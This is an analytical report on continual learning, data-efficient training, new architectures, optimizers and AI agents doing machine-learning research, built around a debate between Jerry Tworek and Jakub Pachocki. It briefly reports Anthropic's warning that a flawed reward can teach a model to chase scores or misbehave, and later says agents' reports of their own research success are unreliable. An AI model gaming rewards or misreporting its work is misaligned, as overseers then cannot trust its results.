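Tworek said of current models that "if they fail, you get kind of hopeless pretty quickly," as quoted in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*. He wouldn't call a system AGI unless it could work through difficulties and get itself unstuck.

Reinforcement learning does have this weakness. In the leap-year example, eight failures out of eight would leave the weights unchanged. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is

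1 − 0.999^8 ≈ 0.8%

so more than 99% of the rounds teach it nothing.

People usually learn more from failure. If only one of 1,000 possible approaches to a problem works, someone who forgets every failure and keeps guessing at random will need 1,000 tries on average. Someone who remembers which approaches failed will need about 500. If each failure also reveals which half of the remaining approaches contains the one that works, about 10 tries are enough.

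Tworek also calls training a "fundamentally fragile process", whereas human learning is robust and corrects itself. Anthropic has seen one kind of fragility in reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic rewards. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December that the company runs thousands of them. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he warned that a flaw in even one reward can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave, because intense training amplifies the flaw. Tworek is therefore right that the current process is delicate, but it doesn't follow that a model that keeps learning would be sturdier. It could also learn bad lessons from its users, and nobody would have tested the new weights.

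### Pachocki's reply: models already learn in context

Around March 2026, the host of Unsupervised Learning asked Pachocki about the new labs working on continual learning and mentioned that some people had left OpenAI to pursue it. Pachocki said the excitement confused him a little. He agrees that continual learning is the goal, but he thinks GPT models have been able to do it since GPT-3, because they can learn in context.

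The accountant's correction about April is an example of in-context learning, because it changed the model's input text but not its weights. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once.

When an agent's first fix for a crashing program fails, the error message is added to the text the agent reads before trying again. The agent can then rule out that fix and perhaps a dozen similar ones. Within this one task, it is like the person who remembers which approaches failed, and it may even learn from a good error message where to look next.

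Reinforcement learning can make a model better at this. If a model makes a mistake, finds the cause, recovers and passes the final check, the reward reinforces every step, including the recovery. Pachocki says the reason to use reinforcement learning at all is that it teaches models to learn in context more efficiently. He adds that models have to become smart enough to recognize whether they are making progress, and that pretraining helps by giving them an idea of what good half-finished work looks like.

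This is a strong reply to the claim that models can't learn from failure. It also bears on Core Automation's reported goal of using 100 times less data, because one sentence about April in the context is enough to adapt the model. Pachocki says in-context learning can adapt a model with even less data than reinforcement learning needs.

But the context window is limited. If an employee produces 50,000 tokens of work a day, a million-token window holds 20 days of work. After that, the agent has to drop or summarize some of the text. Notes can preserve a conclusion such as "this fix doesn't work", but it's less clear that they can preserve the judgment an engineer builds up over a year of fixing the same system. Pretraining does seem to produce something like that judgment by changing the weights.

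So Tworek and Pachocki disagree mostly about where a model should store what it learns. Researchers could help settle this by giving two copies of a model the same year's worth of related tasks in order, letting one keep notes and the other update its weights, and comparing them on the last month's tasks. If the copy with notes did as well at similar cost, there would be much less reason to build Ceres, the constantly learning model from the January pitch.

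When the host asked Pachocki whether scaling pretraining and reinforcement learning was the best path, he said it had brought the most progress so far, but that there were "certainly more ideas and steps to take". Both men have a stake in the question. OpenAI has spent years and enormous sums on the current methods, and Tworek was pitching an alternative to investors the same month he criticized them.

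### Whether large labs can take the risk

Tworek left OpenAI because he found high-risk research hard to do there. He told Core Memory that the large AI companies have become conservative. According to The Decoder's summary, he blames the pressure on labs to keep showing strong models so they can hold on to users and justify what they spend on chips. He also blames the division of researchers into separate teams with fixed responsibilities, because the organization chart then affects which projects are possible. He also says the pay is so high that researchers don't want to risk their jobs on an idea that will probably fail.

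New designs are also at a technical disadvantage because engineers have spent years tuning the transformer. A new architecture will probably look worse in its first test, even if it would eventually perform better. The contestant sankalp's coding agent threw away unfamiliar designs because they started out slower, and a lab that needs a better model next quarter has good reason to do the same.

Pachocki's account partly supports Tworek. He says OpenAI reserves a large share of its compute for the most scalable methods, and asks whether it understands each one and can build on it later. He also says he used to try not to focus too much on short-term model quality, but that it matters more now because researchers use the current model in their work. Both policies are sensible, but they make it harder for unusual ideas to get compute.

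On the other hand, he says most of OpenAI's research is about future technology and is increasingly separate from its short-term product plans. Tworek's own career is the best counterexample to his claim, because OpenAI kept supporting his reinforcement learning project through a long stretch without large gains. OpenAI was smaller and less commercial when that work began, so it may no longer be as patient. Outsiders can't check this, because they don't know which risky projects the large labs are running now.

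Anthropic's success also complicates Tworek's argument. He praises the company for achieving so much with less compute and a smaller team than its rivals. That is encouraging for a startup, but Anthropic did it by applying the usual methods well.

### The algorithms that AI found in October

In October 2026, AI systems from the large labs solved problems that had stumped human experts for decades. Two of the results are new algorithms, the kind of discovery Core Automation wants its agents to make.

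The first concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n variables, each either true or false. The solver must find out whether any assignment of these values meets every condition in a list, where a condition might be "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every assignment takes up to 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that even with faster methods, the number of steps would always grow exponentially with n. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) gives a short introduction to it.

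An internal Claude model refuted the hypothesis on October 16 by finding an algorithm that takes 2^o(n) steps, where the exponent o(n) grows more slowly than n. If the exponent were the square root of n, for example, a problem with 100 variables would take 2^10, or 1,024, steps, compared with 2^100, or about 10^30, by brute force.

The actual results are far less practical than that. OpenAI's model independently found a similar algorithm, and Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out when that algorithm starts to beat brute force. Even the better of the algorithm's two versions tries every assignment unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store.

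The other discovery is a faster way to multiply matrices, or grids of numbers, which is most of the calculation in a neural network. The method taught in school takes about n^3 steps for two n-by-n grids. OpenAI's AI found one that takes about n^2.25, and in November OpenAI released a proof, partly checked by computer, that no method can have a lower exponent. That contradicts a long-standing conjecture that multiplying matrices could be almost as fast as writing them down, which Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Shpilka, an outside researcher, had already turned the October method into an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026).

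When n doubles, the school method needs 8 times as many steps and the new one about 4.8 times as many. This doesn't necessarily make AI training cheaper. If the new method took 1,000 × n^2.25 steps, it would beat n^3 only for grids more than 10,000 numbers wide. Chips may also run the simpler method more efficiently.

Still, these results count against a strong version of Tworek's argument. He made getting unstuck a condition for AGI, and these models got unstuck where generations of computer scientists had not. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that the model found the core algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input. People then helped with the presentation.

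The token count makes it less likely that the model succeeded by making many independent guesses without learning from its failures. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, 14 million tokens allow only 140 attempts. Unless the model was very lucky, each attempt must have had a fair chance of success, or later attempts must have built on earlier ones. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether the 14 million tokens include runs that failed completely, or how many other famous problems the model tried and failed to solve.

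Tworek's claim about what models practise in training is stronger. Pachocki says mathematics was OpenAI's "North Star" for reasoning models because it is easy to measure and can be arbitrarily hard. A computer can also check every detail of a finished proof. Research on learning algorithms is harder to judge, because an idea may look good in a small experiment and then fail in a larger one without anyone being sure why. Tworek said months before these discoveries that agents' own research ideas were usually poor. The October results give some reason to expect better ideas from newer models, but they don't show that a model can identify which of its ideas about training will work.

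These successes provide almost no evidence about whether models can learn after deployment. A model can solve a problem by reasoning for 14 million tokens and still have the same weights afterwards, in which case a new copy would have to read the paper or find the algorithm again. Reading the paper is easy, and for a theorem that may be enough. But a worker who had spent weeks on 3-SAT would probably also be better at the next problem in the field, including in ways they couldn't write down.

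Anthropic calls the model an "internal Claude research model" and doesn't describe its training in the paper, so the training may have included methods beyond the standard ones. If it did, the discovery would show what a large lab can do, but it would be weaker evidence about whether standard methods are enough.

Large labs also keep training new models, which is a slow substitute for continual learning. Anthropic's chart of its own progress shows five models released from April 2026 onwards. Each new model can learn from research published since the last one, but not from what an individual user tells it.

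### Where the recent gains came from

Kaplan's December article offers some of the best evidence for Core Automation's interest in algorithms. He says algorithmic progress has been so rapid in recent years that it has been the main source of growth in what models can do. Algorithmic progress means getting a better model from the same compute, for example by improving the data, the optimizer or the reinforcement learning.

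Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. The figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*. A commenter there notes that the very largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also compares two measures of progress. One is pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token. The other is AECI, Anthropic's internal index of capability, which combines many benchmarks. 机器之心 reports these figures from his charts:

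| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so their loss figures aren't comparable. Among OpenAI's models, though, the loss hardly changed from GPT-4o to o3, while the index rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index.

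Most of that rise came from the method Tworek helped develop. It is probably the best precedent for his new company, because it shows that a new way of training can matter more than a better pretrained model. But o1 kept pretraining and added another training stage, so its lead over GPT-4o in 2024 did not make pretraining obsolete.

In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Tworek worked at OpenAI for nearly all of that period, so it isn't surprising that he left convinced that the training recipe was running into limits.

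In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss began falling faster in February 2026, a month after Tworek left OpenAI. It fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The pretrained model behind o3 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 41%, compared with about 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model.

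Part of the jump could be an artefact, because OpenAI tested the models on a fairly small sample and changed how its models split text into tokens along the way. Progress on general capability tests also hasn't sped up nearly as much as the fall in loss. But Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as confirmation that pretraining never stalled and had merely become boring. He wants to see the loss plotted against training compute, which would help show how much of the gain came from better methods and how much from bigger runs.

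This evidence supports spending money on algorithm research. If better methods now matter more than bigger training runs, a small team with a good idea has a better chance than it would in a contest of spending alone. But the evidence doesn't show that anyone has to replace the current recipe, because the gains Kaplan describes came from improving it. If anything, those gains make replacing it harder. If Core Automation found a method three times as efficient as today's, it would lose that advantage within a year if the large labs tripled the efficiency of the old recipe in that time.

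Kaplan's charts can't settle the argument about continual learning either. Benchmarks generally test a model with fixed weights, so their scores would barely reflect an ability to keep learning on the job. Tworek could be right that something important is missing even if a model has a high AECI score.

Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements pay off only in large training runs. In his invented example, a change makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A small lab working at 10^20 operations could easily mistake the gain for noise and drop the idea.

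Kaplan himself says compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need so much of it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning. The 10^26 figure covers only the training of one model. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million, more than Core Automation's first $100 million. That money would pay for seven runs of 10^25 operations, with almost nothing left for salaries or for the experiments needed to decide what to run.

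## Experiments on new learning algorithms and architectures

Core Automation hasn't published its methods, so the evidence on whether they could work comes from other researchers who are also trying to build models that keep learning, models that learn from far less data, and architectures that gain more from extra compute than transformers do. Axios called the company a developer of continual learning models in August, which suggests it is still pursuing continual learning, even though the launch reports in April didn't mention it.

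Most of the experiments used small models, so the trend across sizes is often more informative than the headline result.

### How a network forgets

Imagine a network with only three weights, a, b and c. It answers an old question by adding a and b, and the right answer is 2. It answers a new question by adding b and c, and the right answer is 4. After learning the old question, the network has these weights:

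a = 1, b = 1, c = 0

Its answer to the new question is 1, which is too low by 3. Both b and c contribute to that answer equally, so gradient descent raises them equally until they add up to 4:

a = 1, b = 2.5, c = 1.5

The new answer is now right, but the old one has gone from 2 to 3.5, which is an example of catastrophic forgetting. The network could have gotten both answers right with a = 1, b = 1, c = 3, but training didn't find that solution because the loss measured only the new question.

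The simplest remedy is replay, which means practising the old question along with the new one. But a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model (trains it further on a narrower set of examples) usually doesn't have the original training data. A model that learned for years would also have more and more old material to practise.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that resembles the accountant's correction about April. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 20 invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked the model questions it hadn't seen, such as how to turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid.

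When the team taught each fact by repeating the same statement, the final model correctly answered only 1% of questions about earlier facts. When they used 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it correctly answered 46%.

In a follow-up, the team trained the model on one fact and then on ten others. Using varied examples for the ten later facts raised accuracy on the first one by about 38 percentage points, while using them for the first fact made no clear difference. So repetitive training on the later facts seems to have damaged what the model had already learned. Some of the forgotten knowledge was apparently still there, but the model couldn't use it to answer questions. In 54 cases where the model failed every question about a fact, it typically still kept 69% of the increase that training had produced in the probability of the original statement.

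Even 46% is poor for a product. The original model got 91% when the fact was in its prompt, although that figure comes from more lenient grading. Each fact also needed 24 training examples, which another AI model wrote. A company that wanted to store every customer's corrections in the weights would need similar examples for each correction.

### Storing new facts in separate weights

In the three-weight network, the trouble came from b because both questions used it. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tried to store new facts in weights that old skills rarely use. They took a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 22 layers and replaced part of one layer with a memory of a million slots. Each token uses only a tiny fraction of these slots.

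This wasn't enough by itself, because some slots do general work such as helping with grammar. The team therefore gave each slot a score:

score = share of the new fact's lookups × ln((B + 1) / (b + 1))

Here B is the number of batches of ordinary text in a background sample, which the team set to 1,000, and b is the number of those batches that used the slot. Suppose one slot accounts for 5% of the new fact's lookups, but all 1,000 batches also used it. The logarithm is then 0, so the slot's score is 0. Another slot accounts for only 1% of the lookups, but just 9 of the 1,000 batches used it, so its score is 0.01 × ln(1001/10), or about 0.046. The software trains the second slot but not the first, because at each step it updates only the 500 slots with the highest scores.

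The team then taught the model 1,000 trivia facts and tested it on a separate set of general questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA, a popular method that trains small add-on grids of numbers instead of the original weights. With sparse memory it fell by 11%, and the model learned at least as many new facts.

It's a big improvement, but the task was fairly easy. A search tool can look up trivia without changing any weights, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. They hope the method will eventually let agents get better at things like coding, which is harder to store as a list of facts. They left larger models to future work. A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), adds the memory layers to existing pretrained models, which should make larger tests take less compute.

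Jessy Lin has since co-founded Engram, a neolab that trains a separate model for each team of users. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders describe training adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, on a team's documents and conversations. That would keep one company's information out of another company's answers. Lin's co-founder Dan Biderman says such a model can sometimes answer in 100 tokens what a leading model would need 100,000 tokens to work out. These are a founder's examples rather than a published experiment, but they show that customers could pay less with continual learning even if notes in a prompt worked equally well, because the model would have much less to read.

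### Protecting the weights that matter

The best results of 2026 come from *Towards Continual Learning* (Chavan, Sareen and colleagues, 2026). One of the team works at the neolab Mirendil. Their method, Subspace Tuning, splits a model's grids of weights into separate patterns and ranks them by strength. The strongest patterns seem to carry much of what the model learned in pretraining, so the method freezes the strongest 99% and trains only the weakest 1%.

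At each step, the optimizer proposes a change to the weights, ΔW. The software then removes every part of it that touches a frozen pattern:

allowed change = (I − UUᵀ) ΔW (I − VVᵀ)

U holds the frozen patterns in the layer's output and V holds those in its input. The filter has to come last because the standard optimizer, Adam, rescales the step for each weight separately, which can push a filtered change back into the frozen patterns. When the team applied the filter before Adam, 69% of the final change ended up in those patterns, compared with none when they applied it afterwards.

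They trained models of several sizes on science questions and checked how far the average score on five general tests fell:

| Parameters | Points lost with ordinary fine-tuning | Points lost with Subspace Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 30.4 | 8.0 |
| 4 billion | 36.5 | 3.6 |
| 8 billion | 33.9 | 0.9 |
| 14 billion | 37.7 | 0.9 |

In a shorter run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the losses were 15.6 and 1.0 points. The protection therefore improves with model size up to about 8 billion parameters and then stays about the same. The 14-billion-parameter model also learned the new task better, reaching 86.5% compared with 78.0% with ordinary fine-tuning.

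The results in medicine and pathology were less impressive. The 8-billion-parameter model with the strictest protection did slightly worse on the new task than it had before any training, so it kept its old skills partly by not learning new ones. A looser version, which recalculates the frozen patterns every ten steps, learned both subjects but lost 9.8 and 8.7 points on the general tests. The ordinary fine-tuning may also be a weak baseline. Chavan and colleagues say they haven't yet fully tuned the learning rate for each method, and some of the measured forgetting came from the model ignoring the requested format or writing code that wouldn't compile, so it may still have had the underlying skill.

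Combining the method with self-distillation worked better. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani et al., 2026) puts an expert's example in the model's prompt, then trains the same model to give the same kind of response without the example. Because the model trains on its own words, its weights don't have to change as much. This is also a compromise between the views of Tworek and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, because the model first learns in context and then moves what it learned into its weights.

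Shenfeld and colleagues report that a single model can learn several skills this way without getting worse at earlier ones. But Chavan and colleagues found that self-distillation alone lowered a reasoning model's scores by 15 to 25 points. When they added Subspace Tuning, the model gained 3.7 points on pathology and lost only 0.8 on the general tests.

Part of the forgetting may have a much simpler cause. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces it to tokens that rarely appear in the new data. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on English medical notes that contain no Korean. Every training step slightly lowers the probability of each Korean token, because it's never the right answer, and nothing raises it again. Adam makes this worse because it divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so even tiny gradients produce full-sized steps if they are consistent. A one-line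 change to the optimizer removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, with models of up to 12 billion parameters. The eighth was unstable.

*Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (Cho, Chunara and Cha, 2026) has a model write test questions about its old knowledge, then shrinks any weight change that would alter its answers. This method, too, recovered a larger share of what ordinary fine-tuning destroys as the Qwen3 models got bigger.

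Several independent teams have made forgetting much less severe, and two of them found their remedies work better on larger models. These results support Tworek's view that continual learning is achievable. They also mean others may achieve it before he does, using transformers and gradient descent.

The tests were very short, though. Chavan and colleagues trained models on two or three tasks in a row, while a model that learned from its users might update its weights thousands of times. O'Neill and colleagues tried a related idea on their stream of 20 facts, pushing successive updates into separate directions. This raised accuracy on the earlier facts only from 44.4% to 46.7%. Subspace Tuning protects the pretrained patterns rather than protecting each new fact from the next one, and it's unclear how well it would do on a long stream of facts.

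### Weights that change at different speeds

*Nested Learning* (2025) proposes a new architecture, Hope, in which some blocks of weights update often as the model processes text, while others change slowly and retain older knowledge. In one experiment, the researchers converted Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters by giving their blocks different update speeds and training them on another 15 billion tokens. The converted models beat several older continual learning methods at classifying text as new categories were added in stages.

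A more revealing test used Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with very little text on the internet. An ordinary model could translate each language to some extent when given learning materials for it in context. When the model had to learn one language and then the other, its performance dropped sharply. Hope with three extra levels of memory also learned them one after the other, and it almost matched the ordinary model's performance on each language separately.

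This counts against Pachocki's argument that models can already learn continually in context, because in-context learning had its own forgetting problem here. But today's best models are much better at using long contexts than an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so they might not have that problem on the same test.

### Losing the ability to learn

A model that learns for years could also become worse at learning, a problem called loss of plasticity. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained image networks on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart. With ordinary training, accuracy on new tasks could fall from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as for a network with no hidden layers.

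Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps a running score of how much each unit in the network contributes. Every so often it resets a few of the least useful units to random values so the network can use them to learn new things. This kept the networks learning through thousands of tasks.

Sutton, who is now at Oak Lab, considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm, according to Sequoia Capital. The 2024 experiments show that a network can stay good at learning new tasks, but they don't establish Sutton's claim, because a network that resets its least used units could still forget old ones. The experiments also used small networks rather than language models.

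Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, found a related problem in language models. Models that spent the first half of pretraining on code, mathematics, German or Finnish, and the second half mostly on English, ended up clearly worse at English than models that had started with it. This held at 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. In small image networks, the same kind of handicap shrank sharply as the networks grew. It probably persisted in the language models because the researchers trained the larger ones on more data, which left them no more spare capacity than the smaller ones.

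Harwani and Zheng reduced the handicap by replacing 30% of the training steps with a small sample of English from the start. This worked for every combination they tried at 1 billion parameters. The method is useful for a developer who plans to teach a model code later. But it requires knowing in advance what the model will have to learn, and nobody knows that for details such as when each customer's financial year starts.

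### What 100 times less data would take

Core Automation's reported target of using 100 times less data is easier to judge with a formula from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, better known as the Chinchilla paper. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the loss with

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

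N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and training text, since nobody can predict language perfectly. The second is the error added by the model's limited size, and the third is the error added by limited data.

If D falls by a factor of 100, the last term grows by 100^0.28, or about 3.6. For a model with 400 billion parameters, the formula gives:

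| Training tokens | Cost of limited model | Cost of limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1.82 |
| 150 billion | 0.05 | 0.30 | 2.04 |

A 0.22 increase in loss means that the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by about 20%. A bigger model can't make up for this, because even infinitely many parameters would lower the loss by only 0.05. Core Automation would have to reduce the part of the loss that comes from limited data by about 72%.

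*Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) refitted the formula to data recovered from the original paper's charts and got an exponent of about 0.37 instead of 0.28. With that exponent, a hundredfold cut in data makes the data term 5.4 times as large, but the term starts out smaller, so the loss rises by about 0.14, which a bigger model still couldn't offset. Both fits are rough guides at 15 trillion tokens, because the original experiments used far less text.

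The formula describes models trained on each piece of text about once. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how much better a developer could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. The team trained on the same text many times, with larger models and stronger regularization (penalties that stop a model from memorizing its training text). They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions (ensembling), which cancels out some of their mistakes because each model makes somewhat different ones.

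With 200 million tokens, the combination needed 5.17 times less data than their standard recipe. That figure is an estimate of the best the method could do with unlimited parameters and unlimited models in the ensemble, so no single training run achieved it. Running many large models for every user would also be expensive, so the team trained one model to imitate an ensemble eight times its size, and it kept 83% of the benefit.

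The team predicts that the saving will persist with more data. If it persists at 150 billion tokens, 750 times as much text as the team used in that result, those tokens could be as useful as about 780 billion. Core Automation wants them to be as useful as 15 trillion, which would require a further improvement of about 19 times.

The team's largest reported saving, which is much closer to 100-fold, is 17.5-fold on mathematical text, compared with simply continuing to train a model on it. But the model had already gone through general pretraining, and mathematics is a single subject. A saving like that could help a company a lot if it wanted to specialize existing models. To replace pretraining, it would still have to supply the general knowledge.

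These gains come from using more compute per token, which makes sense for a large lab that is running out of good text but is much less attractive for a startup with $100 million. Core Automation probably needs a method that uses less data without much extra compute, and the experiments on data efficiency provide little evidence about whether one exists.

### Architectures that scale better

A design that scales better than the transformer would save a growing share of compute as models get bigger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the previous leading design, also grew with compute, while many smaller improvements gave about the same saving at every size tested.

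Most of today's challengers replace attention, which searches every earlier token at each step, with some form of linear attention. This keeps one grid of numbers, M, and adds each new token to it:

new M = old M + v kᵀ

The vector k works like a label, and v is the content to store under it. The grid stays the same size however long the text gets, so doubling the length only doubles the work.

The drawback is that the contents pile up. If a text first says the financial year starts in January and later corrects this to April, the grid returns a blend of both. Newer designs use the delta rule, which first removes what the grid already has under the same label:

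new M = old M (I − k kᵀ) + v kᵀ

If k has length 1, looking up the label afterwards returns only April. The grid is effectively a small set of weights that the model changes as it reads, so this research overlaps with the work on continual learning.

*Nested Learning* compares many such designs at two sizes. These are the average scores of some of them on eight tests of language and common sense:

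| Design | 760 million parameters, 30 billion tokens | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| RetNet (linear attention) | 48.2 | 52.6 |
| DeltaNet (delta rule) | 49.6 | 51.4 |
| Samba (attention and a linear design) | 51.5 | 54.5 |
| Hope | 52.3 | 58.0 |

Hope's lead over the transformer grew from 2.2 points at the smaller model size to 4.7 at the larger, as one would expect if it scaled better. But its lead in predicting Wikipedia text shrank from 0.26 to 0.22 in loss, converted from the paper's perplexity figures. With only two sizes, and a different amount of data per parameter at each, nobody can tell whether Hope improves faster with scale.

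The compute saving looks substantial. The smaller Hope model performed almost as well as the larger transformer, which had 1.7 times as many parameters and was trained on 3.3 times as much text. The transformer therefore used nearly six times as much training compute by the usual estimate, which multiplies parameters by tokens and ignores any extra computation for Hope's updates. If a gain that large held up in much bigger models, every leading lab would want it.

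Designs without attention still have trouble finding details in long texts. The team hid a number in 16,000 tokens of text and asked each model for it. The transformer found it 94% of the time, Hope 78%, and RWKV-7, a linear design, 13%. When the text contained several similar items, the transformer was right 61% of the time and Hope 15%. A version of Hope that kept full attention did about as well as the transformer on both tests. The paper argues that a fixed-size memory with a similar objective shouldn't be expected to beat attention as models and datasets grow.

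Hybrids, which keep some attention layers, have therefore made the most progress. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe et al., 2024) compared a transformer and a hybrid, each with 8 billion parameters and trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. The hybrid scored 2.65 points higher on average across 12 standard tests. *Kimi Linear*, a 2025 report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made a comparison at 48 billion parameters, of which the model uses 3 billion for each token. It estimates that the hybrid is about 1.16 times as efficient with training compute. The larger benefit is speed, since the hybrid can generate text up to six times as fast when the context reaches a million tokens.

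A factor of 1.16 is useful, but the large labs could probably match it within weeks by improving their current recipe. These hybrids are more like more efficient transformers than replacements for them. The evidence for Core Automation's claim is already fairly good if the claim is about long texts, but large-scale comparisons give it little support so far if it means that loss will fall more steeply with training compute.

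### Optimizers

Core Automation's co-founder Rohan Anil is best known for work on optimizers, and here the evidence bears directly on one of the founders' own records. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Shampoo, which Gupta, Koren and Singer introduced in 2018, also takes into account how weights in the same grid tend to move together. If G is the grid of gradients, Shampoo keeps running totals of GGᵀ and GᵀG, called L and R, and takes a step in the direction

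L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4)

Imagine a long, narrow valley that runs diagonally across a map. Adam can stretch the map only north to south or east to west, which doesn't help much. Shampoo can rotate the map before stretching it, so that the next step points more directly towards the bottom.

Calculating those roots is slow. *Scalable Second Order Optimization for Deep Learning* (Anil et al., 2020) moved that work to ordinary processors while the AI chips continued training. On a translation task, this version needed 49% fewer steps, but each step took about 16% longer, so it reached the same quality in about 40% less time. This is good evidence that Anil can make an elegant but impractical algorithm useful.

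Shampoo's descendants include SOAP, which runs Adam in Shampoo's rotated coordinates, and Muon, which is roughly Shampoo without its record of past gradients. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen et al., 2025) compared ten optimizers, each carefully tuned. The best of this family were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the usual version of Adam, on models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Earlier studies had often reported larger gains because they compared a well-tuned new optimizer with a badly tuned AdamW.

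Moonshot AI reported a better result in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), estimating that Muon needs only about 52% of the compute that AdamW does. The company then used a version of Muon to train the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which shows that Muon works at a very large scale. But Moonshot didn't train a second Kimi K2 with AdamW, so the run doesn't show how much compute Muon saved at that size. The two studies disagree about the trend as well as the amount, and a saving of at most about half is far smaller than the improvement Core Automation is hoping for.

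Switching optimizers doesn't eliminate forgetting either. When Chavan and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on science questions, it lost 21.5 points with Muon and 25.5 with the standard optimizer.

The optimizer used in pretraining may matter more. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares AdamW with SAM, an optimizer designed to find weights that can change slightly with little harm to performance. This should reduce forgetting, because later training changes the weights. In one comparison, models pretrained with SAM forgot 80% less than models pretrained with AdamW when both later learned to write code equally well. For models with 60 million parameters, the advantage grew as pretraining increased from 12 billion to 192 billion tokens.

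The largest of these models had only 150 million parameters, and SAM usually needs about twice as much compute per step. But models trained with SAM did better after further training, even when their pretraining loss was no better or slightly worse. A lab that chose its optimizer by pretraining loss alone would have rejected SAM. Core Automation wants models that keep learning, so it has a reason to also compare optimizers by how models perform after further training.

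Shampoo, Muon and SAM still use gradients to decide how to change the weights. The more radical idea in the January pitch was to replace gradient descent altogether. *The Art of Not Forgetting* (2026) describes one attempt, in which each part of the network learns from local signals. The network forgot much less than a transformer of the same size over 15 kinds of text, but was substantially less accurate.

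## Tests of AI agents on machine-learning research

People came up with the ideas behind Subspace Tuning, Hope and Muon. Core Automation wants agents to take over much of that work, so its plan depends on how well agents can do machine-learning research. The best agents are now good at improving an existing training method when they have a clear score to aim for. They are much worse at inventing a new method, and their reports of their own success are unreliable.

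### One turn of the loop

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released AutoResearch in March 2026. In this small, free project, a coding agent tries to improve the training of a small language model on a single graphics chip until its owner stops it. The default model has 50.3 million parameters, according to VibeCodeHQ, less than half as many as the smallest GPT-2.

The owner writes instructions in plain English. The agent may change anything in one file of about 630 lines, which contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop. It may not change the file that prepares the data and calculates the score.

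The score is the number of bits per byte the model needs to encode text it hasn't trained on:

bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

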